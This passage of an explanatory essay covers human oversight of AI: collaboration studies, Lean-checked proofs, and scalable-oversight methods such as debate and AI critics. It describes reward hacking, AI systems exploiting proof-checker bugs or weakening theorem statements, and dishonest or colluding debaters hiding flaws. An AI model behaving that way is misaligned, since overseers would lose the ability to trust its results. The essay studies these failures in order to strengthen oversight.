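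Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or its level of confidence, did not significantly change how a person and an AI together compared with the better of the two alone. But the experiments varied widely, and most asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. In the few where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could have been due to chance.

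Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered only generative AI and found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = +0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, which avoids having the weaker performer review everything the stronger one does.

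### Doctors, judges and forecasters

Recent medical studies show in more detail how people lose the benefit of a better performer's advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 American generalist physicians six cases each, of the kind that generalists refer to specialists. The physicians handled two cases with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Physicians scored higher with access to AI, but still below leading models working alone.

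The physicians often left out GPT-5.4's good recommendations. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4 as they used it. The physicians evidently knew things that the model's recommendations lacked, but discarding its advice lowered their scores more than contributing their own raised them. A person can therefore improve a better performer's work by adding to it without overriding any of it, at least where an unnecessary addition does little harm.

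In other trials too, doctors with AI did not reliably outperform AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial from the same year in which doctors working with AI diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, but not demonstrably better than the AI alone.

The break-even rule also applies when a machine corrects people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions and then could revise their answers after seeing an AI system's. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 right ones to wrong ones. They were about 12 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The break-even ratio at their starting accuracy was 2.4. At the same 12-to-1 ratio, revising would reduce the accuracy of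 anyone who was already right more than about 92% of the time.

A machine's overall accuracy can hide a large difference in accuracy between its positive and negative answers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied a hospital system that introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 16% of the software's positive answers but only 3% of its negative ones.

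They had good reason to treat the two answers differently. Software of this kind typically detects 88% of clots and correctly clears 86% of healthy scans. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, it will flag 88 of them, along with 126 healthy people. It will clear the other 786 patients, 774 of them healthy. A flag is therefore more likely to be wrong than right, and the break-even ratio for overriding one is 0.7, compared with 64.5 for overriding an all-clear.

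The radiologists rejected 30% of flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting a flag. On the second scan, the radiologist and the software agreed that there was no clot in 65% of these cases and that there was one in 31%. This suggests that many of the rejections were right, but the evidence is weak because only 3.8% of all patients had a second scan so soon and a clot can form or dissolve between scans.

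Judges seem to override less well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in bail cases. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and a court that could identify them might reasonably let them override more often than their colleagues.

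In a tournament on forecasting the prospects of new business ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining the best human expert's forecasts with the best model's did no better than the model alone. No other pairing of a person and a model helped either. The people and the models made their forecasts separately, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from working together.

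### Chess teams

For years, chess was the usual example of people improving a strong machine. In 1998, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005, a chess website held a tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had chess programs. They were skilled mainly at deciding which positions the programs should examine more deeply.

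This advantage shrank as the programs improved. Today, a player who rejects a top program's move in the middle of a game is usually making a mistake. People still work with programs in correspondence chess, where the international federation allows computer help and players can take days over a move. The players choose openings and decide which lines to analyze. Nearly all games between leading players end in draws, so it is hard to tell how much the human adds.

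### Mistakes that people can see

Chess programs have few weaknesses that a person can spot, but general-purpose AI models have more, as *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in each group differ only in small details. Each group is based on a question that at least one model got wrong and at least three out of four people got right.

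The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But when they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, they succeeded only 85.8% of the time on average. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

People weren't more accurate overall. A single person got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed the ones that people found hardest. Overriding the best models at every disagreement would probably have lowered their scores. But people and models tended to have different weaknesses. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest areas.

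A person who overrides a model only when it has miscounted the mugs may therefore do better than the break-even ratio, even if the model is more accurate overall. Asking another model may help less, because models can make the same mistakes. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. But Kelly and colleagues tested whether people could answer the questions, not whether they would notice a model's wrong answer, and someone who sees a model confidently answer "five" may not bother to count.

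The same applies to a system that is superhuman at its main task. An AI system might plan an operation better than any surgeon and still misread which side of the body a photograph shows. A nurse who could not have made the plan can see that mistake and stop the operation.

### Overriding because people want something else

When a patient and a machine disagree about whether a scan shows a tumor, the machine's accuracy is a good reason to trust it. But if the machine recommends chemotherapy because it will probably add three months to the patient's life, a patient who doesn't want to spend those months in a hospital can refuse without making a mistake, even if the machine is right about the three months. Similarly, a chess player who needs a win to take first place may reject the program's best move because it leads to a safe draw.

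The accuracy figures apply only to disagreements about facts, which studies can easily mix up with other disagreements. Wu and colleagues told their specialists to rate medical harm and ignore cost, so a physician who left out an expensive test because the patient couldn't afford it might have lost points. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites earlier research in which doctors produced more practical and cost-effective plans than a conversational AI. In its own study of nine primary care physicians, the disagreement in one case was about sound medical practice, and the physician rightly rejected the AI's advice to start a thyroid drug before a test had confirmed the diagnosis.

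The bail results are open to the same doubt. If judges override the algorithm to predict better, overrides that are no better than random are a failure. But a judge might release a risky defendant because jail would leave three children without a parent. A measure of accuracy cannot show how well judges weigh such factors, which the algorithm ignores.

People can also defend a factual mistake as a preference. A patient who refuses a drug may place little value on its benefits, or may believe that its side effects are ten times as common as they are. A machine can help by predicting what each option would lead to and leaving the choice to the patient. The patient needs to understand the predictions and have good reason to believe them, but doesn't need to predict better than the machine.

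## Controlling results through machine-checked proof

A patient who can't predict the effects of a treatment needs some other reason to believe a machine's predictions. Mathematicians often have a very good reason to believe a machine's proof, because software can check each step. This check works equally well whether the proof comes from a student or from an AI system that outperforms every mathematician.

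### Four lines of statement, 13 million lines of proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical arguments written in a formal language. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as both a programming language and a tool for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. Lean comes with Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that it has already checked.

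Suppose someone wants to know whether the sum of two even numbers is always even. They define a number as even if it equals k + k for some whole number k, and state the theorem that if a and b are even, then a + b is even. An AI system proves it by writing a as k + k and b as m + m, then rearranging their sum into (k + m) + (k + m), which has the required form. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

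This proof is easy to follow, but a person who understands the statement and the definition of "even", and who trusts the kernel, has good reason to believe the theorem without following it. The same holds when the proof is far too long to read. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the Lean statement of the theorem, which is four lines long. The proof, which Anthropic's model Claude wrote in August 2026, is about 13 million lines long.

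The kernel rejects every invalid proof (h = 1) and no valid one (f = 0), so by the break-even rule for overrides, the check helps no matter how good the system is.

The kernel can have bugs, though. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Kumar had produced it with help from AI, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, writes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report. Another checker, written by different programmers, did not have the same bug. But according to Lean's release notes, a proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in the second checker. Using several checkers makes a false proof much less likely to be accepted, but an AI system rewarded for getting proofs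 accepted may be good at finding the remaining bugs.

### Ten thousand agents and one fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians could not determine whether, under these equations, the speed of a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could grow without limit in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

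OpenAI's staff chose the problems, starting with every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. The Navier–Stokes problem has four official versions, and staff asked some groups of AI agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Then about 100 agents solved a similar problem for fluids without viscosity, or internal friction. Staff took this to mean Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new solution. Later they used a coding agent to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to the others.

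The agents did the mathematics. The successful group of about 10,000 sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. They had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model spent 17 hours writing and checking a Lean version. The agents also built on human work, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the strategy behind the proof.

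No one could have read all those messages as the agents wrote them. The staff steered by choosing goals and responding to results, and the final check did not require them to follow the agents' work.

OpenAI also published a written proof for people to read, which Lean did not check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why this matters with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a bad proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked the chatbot to turn the argument into a Lean proof, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the result, which confirmed the theorem but not the argument they had started with.

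Bastounis and colleagues found smaller mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. For example, one estimate in the written proof requires information about four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean check establishes the theorem. Readers can therefore rely on the check to know whether the fluid can break down, but they still have to examine the written proof themselves if they want to learn the method from it.

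### The right kind of space

When a globe spins, its axis stays in place. For decades, mathematicians asked whether something similar is true in a Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles. This question, the invariant subspace problem, is whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved kind of transformation, keeps some smaller closed part of the space within itself. In December 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample found by an internal version of Claude. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

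The type of space mattered because Per Enflo and Charles Read had already built such operators in the 1980s for Banach spaces, a broader class of spaces that have lengths but may not have angles. A formal proof about Banach spaces would have passed the check without answering the open question. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) therefore traced the definitions behind the Lean statement and confirmed that it was about Hilbert spaces. Three separate checkers accepted the proof. The auditors also removed the requirement that the smaller part be closed, which makes the claim false, and confirmed that Lean then rejected the proof.

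Two preprints from 2023 claimed that every such operator has an invariant subspace. Mathematicians can now conclude that both are wrong without finding the mistake in either.

AI systems did nearly all of the mathematical work on both the Navier–Stokes and invariant subspace problems and succeeded where people had failed for decades, yet people could reliably judge the results. Human control and automation were both high on the question of whether a theorem is true.

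### Having the answer without the understanding

Most mathematicians want more from a proof than assurance that a theorem is true. On September 3, 2026, five days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes might spoil the problem "as a source of further advances". Engineers already know from experience what their fluid simulations can and cannot do, so Tao expected little direct practical benefit from an answer. The hope was that people would develop new methods while looking for it.

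Henry Cohn, another mathematician, thinks a lack of understanding eventually affects the choice of questions too. "Nobody can figure out what they need to know" without understanding, Cohn (2026) writes in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*. If so, mathematicians could keep perfect control over which theorems they accept while gradually becoming worse at setting goals, because proof checkers can't restore their ability to decide which theorems to pursue.

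The loss may be temporary when people can study the proof afterwards. The mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation of Claude's operator within days. In November, Tristan Buckmaster, Levent Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu used AI to produce a human-readable proof about fluids without viscosity, along with a Lean version. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists this proof first among several new results, ordered by how "digested" they were.

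Proof assistants can also help people understand proofs. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, still had doubts about one of his own proofs, so a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. In a 2026 presentation, Lean's developers say the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze described Lean as an assistant in navigating the "thick jungle" of the argument. But people have to do this work after they have the answer, and they may have less reason to do it when AI systems produce proofs much faster than anyone can understand them.

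### Proving something other than what people meant

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a tempting but incorrect version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An AI system asked to settle the statement could give a correct one-line disproof, and someone who did not notice that it allows zero might announce that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

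Mistakes that make a statement false often come to light when nobody can prove the statement. This helps in checking the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large class of mathematical objects. The AI company Axiom has proved the theorem in Lean, but its statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, the best evidence that those lines are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. A wrong definition would probably have left a gap in the list or added something that did not belong.

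This safeguard fails when the mistake makes a statement too weak, because the weaker version may be easier to prove. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 papers, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code might assume that the code covered its main result.

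People can reduce this risk by writing the statement themselves before the AI system starts work. Lean's developers offer a tool, Comparator, that keeps the statement in a separate file from the proof and keeps a list of the axioms the proof may use. The system then cannot get a proof accepted by changing the statement. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if AI writes all their proofs.

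AI systems can help translate ordinary mathematical language into Lean, but Bastounis and colleagues argue that no computer could resolve every ambiguity. They show that resolving them all is, in general, harder than predicting whether any given program will eventually stop, which is itself impossible for computers. Their result concerns the hardest possible cases, so people may still be able to translate a particular theorem correctly. For example, mathematicians settled on the Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem without much trouble.

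Outside mathematics, people often cannot formally state what they want proved. Officials could ask for a proof that a thirty-year plan stays within a budget, but nobody knows how to state in Lean that the plan would leave the country better off.

### A true theorem about encryption

Even when a theorem states exactly what its authors meant, people may need other information. In November 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. Lean had checked the proofs. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper described a new quantum attack, while the other three supported the security of lattice systems. Rumors had circulated for two weeks, including false claims that RSA, a widely used older system, had been broken.

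The Lean proofs could not settle whether a bank that uses lattice encryption should replace it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, considered that question in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. It concluded that the new attack would need vastly more computation against current US standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with about 300 digits, would not be nearly enough to break the weakest versions of those standards.

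The theorem is about how the difficulty of an attack grows with the size n of a certain part of the system. A made-up example shows why this can matter so little in practice. Suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes n^(10 log₂ n) steps.

| Size (n) | Steps in the old attack | Steps in the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^640 |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 | 2^2,560 |

The new attack is far better at the larger size and much worse at the smaller one. The US standards keep n at 256 and increase security by adding more parts of that size. Someone who didn't know this could understand every word of the theorem and still draw the wrong conclusion about the bank.

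The panel recommended continuing the move to quantum-resistant encryption and choosing the highest security level that each application can support. It also expects the attack to improve soon. Lean can check an argument about how many steps a known attack takes, but the bank has to rely on the cryptographers' judgment about attacks that nobody has found. Even that judgment came partly from AI models, which the cryptographers used to help optimize the attack and estimate the resources it requires.

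### Software with a proof

Outside mathematics, software is the easiest AI work to check with machine-checked proof, because programs are written in exact languages and programmers can often state formally what a program should do. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a general-purpose AI system that translated zlib, a file compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, which cover only the inputs somebody tries, and the system then proved that the code was correct for every possible input.

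Older evidence suggests that such proofs help prevent errors. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, on random programs. They found errors in every compiler they tried, including CompCert, whose developers had proved most of it correct. CompCert's errors were in the parts without a proof.

Specifying a program can be harder than it looks, though. Compression software, for example, should obviously return the original file after compressing and decompressing it, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets this requirement. Encryption software can produce the right output every time and still reveal a secret key through small differences in how long it takes to run. A proof rules this out only if someone thought to include timing in the specification.

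A proof about a program also assumes that the software and hardware running the program work properly. In April 2026, commenters on Hacker News (2026) discussed a memory bug in Lean's runtime, the code that programs written in Lean need to run. The bug was outside the kernel, so it gave no reason to doubt Lean's mathematical proofs. But a program with a flawless proof could still fail if the runtime was faulty.

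Despite these limits, proofs could give people who supervise coding agents more control than they get from approving individual commands. A hospital could require a proof that new software never lets one patient open another's records, and reject any version without one. Its staff would need to understand that rule and how the software defines a patient and a record, but not the code. They would still have to try the software to learn whether a tired doctor could quickly find the right record.

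## Using AI to help people judge AI work

A hospital can require a proof that its software keeps patients' records apart, but nobody knows how to state in Lean that a treatment plan is wise or that a research paper is important. People who cannot judge such work alone may be able to do so with help from another AI system. Researchers call these methods scalable oversight because they hope the help will improve as fast as the systems people have to judge.

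Scalable oversight tries to restore real authority to overseers by giving them enough reliable information to decide for themselves, even if they never become as good at the task as the system.

### Dividing one hard judgment into easier ones

A reader may be unable to judge whether a long research paper is good. In slides for a talk, Leike (2019) breaks that question into smaller ones: whether the paper is well written, whether it is novel, and whether its experiments and proofs are correct. The reader can answer some of these alone and use AI assistants for the rest. One assistant might search for earlier papers with the same idea, and another might repeat the experiments.

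This is task decomposition. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made it part of a plan for training AI. In ordinary reward modeling, people compare a system's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the system to score well by those predictions. This stops working when people can't tell which output is better, so the plan is to apply the method recursively:

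1. Developers train assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided, such as finding an earlier paper with the same idea.
2. People use these assistants to judge harder work, such as whole papers, and a new reward model learns from the assisted judgments.
3. Developers use that reward model to train a more capable system, which can then help people judge still harder work.

People divide up only the evaluation. The system can write the paper in any way, including ways no person would have thought of.

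This approach assumes that judging work is easier than doing it, which Leike thinks is true of many tasks. A sudoku puzzle, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. The assumption is less clearly true of a government's thirty-year plan, because each part can look sensible when the whole is not. The new port and the new railway might both depend on hiring the same construction workers.

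Mistakes can build up too. Suppose a verdict depends on four answers, each right 95% of the time, and one wrong answer spoils it. If the mistakes are independent, the verdict will be sound 81% of the time. If each of the four answers depends on four smaller ones that are right 95% of the time, the verdict depends on 16 answers and will be sound only 44% of the time.

### Questioning a stronger prover

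Another approach comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a limited checker, the verifier, questions a more powerful prover to test a claim the verifier could not work out alone. Suppose a color-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. If she gets all 20 right, he has an excellent reason to believe her, although he still can't see the difference.

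People checking an AI's claims can make mistakes in following the procedure. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for this by basing its guarantees on both how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose one failed check is enough to reject a claim. If a false claim passes each check 30% of the time, it will pass five independent checks only 0.24% of the time. But if the person also wrongly fails a true claim in 5% of checks, five checks will reject 23% of true claims.

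*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

A board game shows why a second prover helps. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within 50 moves. A full argument would have to answer every sequence of moves Black might make, so it would be too long for anyone to read. In a debate, one side plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge watches a single game, needing to know only the rules. If both sides play perfectly, White wins exactly when White can force a win.

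Irving and colleagues expressed this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they take. A judge with limited time who examines an answer directly can settle questions in the class NP, where answers are quick to check once somebody has found them. If the same judge watches a debate between perfect players, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is larger than NP. PSPACE includes many questions about who can win a game. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that inspecting very few bits of the debate's transcript can be enough for the judge.

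These results assume perfect debaters, so Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with imperfect ones. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. When two AI debaters competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### A contract too long to read

Suppose a city council is about to sign a 1,200-page contract with a company that will run its water supply. A councillor has an hour to find out whether the company could raise prices faster than inflation without the council's consent. Two AI systems that have read the whole contract argue opposite sides of the question.

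The first debater points to clause 14, which limits price increases to inflation. Its opponent accepts this but says that clause 88 lifts the limit after an emergency, to pay for repairs. The first debater replies that only the council can declare an emergency, and the opponent says that the company can too. They now disagree about one definition on page 1,043. The councillor checks it and finds that "the council or the operator" may declare an emergency. The operator is the company, so it can raise prices faster than inflation after declaring an emergency itself.

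The councillor hasn't checked that clauses 14 and 88 say what the debaters claimed. She still has some reason to believe the debaters, because each would have gained by exposing a false claim that helped the other.

Debaters can narrow a dispute quickly. If two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, each can state the result after step 512. If those results differ, there is a mistake in the first half. Otherwise, there is one in the second half. Each round halves the disputed section, so after ten rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

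The councillor's verdict is only as good as several assumptions:

- At least one debater has noticed the definition on page 1,043.
- The debaters really are competing. Two that cooperated could both ignore clause 88.
- She can look at the contract itself and doesn't have to trust a debater's quotation.
- She can understand the passage in dispute. If the debaters had disagreed about how courts interpret "emergency", she might have needed a lawyer.
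- There is a short passage that settles the matter, and the honest debater can find it.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The last assumption has caused the most trouble in theory. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe 2019 research at OpenAI on how people could get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. Experiments on debate ran into obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments in which both debaters know there is an error but neither can find it.

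The standard example concerns prime numbers, which can't be divided evenly by any smaller number except 1. A quick test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding a divisor, and finding one might take centuries. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It splits the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If it challenges the wrong range, it loses. If it picks the right one by luck, the dishonest debater splits that range into ten smaller ones.

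In this example, the judge could run the quick test and ignore the argument. But for many questions no such test exists.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that an honest debater can win with limited computation in a different kind of debate, where the debaters write out the entire argument in a form that people could judge. This is demanding, because a debater defending a large program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

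Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, found a way to still narrow a debate to a claim small enough for a person to check. One debater, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim further. A person judges the final subclaim, and the prover gains if the estimates turn out to be wrong in the direction it named.

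With the 600-digit number, the estimator can maintain that the number is not prime and give each range a 90% chance of containing no divisor. It doesn't have to find the range that contains one. The prover can't find that range either, so it will probably pick a range with no divisor, where the estimate is off by only a tenth. After the next split, the estimate will probably be off by only a hundredth. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

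The method also burdens honest provers, because an estimator can cast a little doubt on each of many true subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an argument to be stable. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small.

Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4 × 5% = 20%, so the multiplier ρ is 4. In an argument with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to undermine the conclusion.

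Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable, using a comparable amount of computation. The amount may not be comparable if the prover makes many subclaims at once, since their upper limit on the estimator's work grows more than eightfold with each added subclaim. In a July 2026 revision, they corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

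The method errs on the side of caution, rejecting some true claims. Overseers of a superhuman system could therefore reject some of its best work, which may consist of long chains of reasoning in which every step matters. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case, and people can rely on it only because Lean's kernel checks every line.

### What happened when people judged debates

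Early experiments on scalable oversight had mixed results. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic found that people chatting with an unreliable language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Julian Michael's team then hired members of New York University's debate team to argue about stories that the judges had not read. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael reported that judges did significantly better with two debaters than with a single adviser. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in a similar setup, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when AI judges could see all the information, debate did not reliably beat letting them answer directly.

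The single adviser was often a weak baseline because experimenters usually told it to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Most people who ask an AI system for advice get its own answer, which may be right much more than half the time.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 507 people. The questions covered ten technologies that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones). Each person chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

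| What the judges read or did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate, judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consulted a single adviser, judged alone | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then combined weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debate corrected many false beliefs. About half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed, which helps explain why some groups started below 50%. Even after reading a debate, though, a person was only a little more reliable than a coin flip. The evidence is poor for Carro and colleagues' view that the benefit also carried over to related questions. Accuracy on those rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

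Replacing people with weaker AI judges did not reliably help. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant. When groups of similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

### A critic whose claims the judge can check

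A simpler method is to have one AI system criticize another's work. Even a critic that is often wrong can help if people can check the problems it points out. In the earlier example, a careful reviewer made a 99% accurate machine worse by changing 50 wrong answers and 198 right ones out of 10,000. If a critic flags those same 248 answers, a person who can tell which ones are wrong will raise accuracy to 99.5% and only has to examine the flagged answers.

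*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. One of those studies found that larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticize. Whether AI criticism keeps up therefore depends on whether models improve as critics faster than their work becomes harder to criticize.

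Elasky and colleagues studied this with AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the same judge also assessed solutions that the strong model defended without a critic.

The critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have accepted. A good critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input that made the program fail.

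In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. That is plausible, but the study had only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so we can't tell from it how much each condition matters. In an updated post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team adds a set of math problems and reports that debate helps judges above a certain level of ability.

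A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. This is encouraging for low-effort oversight, but it does little to confirm the theory of debate, in which the benefit comes from narrowing a dispute over many rounds.

### Training with a critic

The critics and debaters described so far helped to judge finished work. Developers can also use them in training, where the judge's verdicts shape what a system learns. This is a harder test, because the system may learn to win the judge's approval instead of doing the task well, a problem known as reward hacking.

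Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model on math problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to check the judge, not in training. When the judge worked alone, it gave the model rising scores even as the model's answers got worse. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic earned points for convincing it that an answer was wrong.

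| Method of training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. It raised the highest score only slightly, but the score also didn't decline later, which may matter more. Without known answers, developers can't tell when to stop training, so with the judge alone they might continue long after the model has started to get worse.

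In early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing long criticisms, which the judge favored. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critics to 150 words, which also keeps them from fully explaining subtle errors. They think that without such limits, critics will probably learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They also caution that their judge and their model were similar in design, so people judging a superhuman system may make different kinds of mistakes.

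### Learning from a weaker teacher

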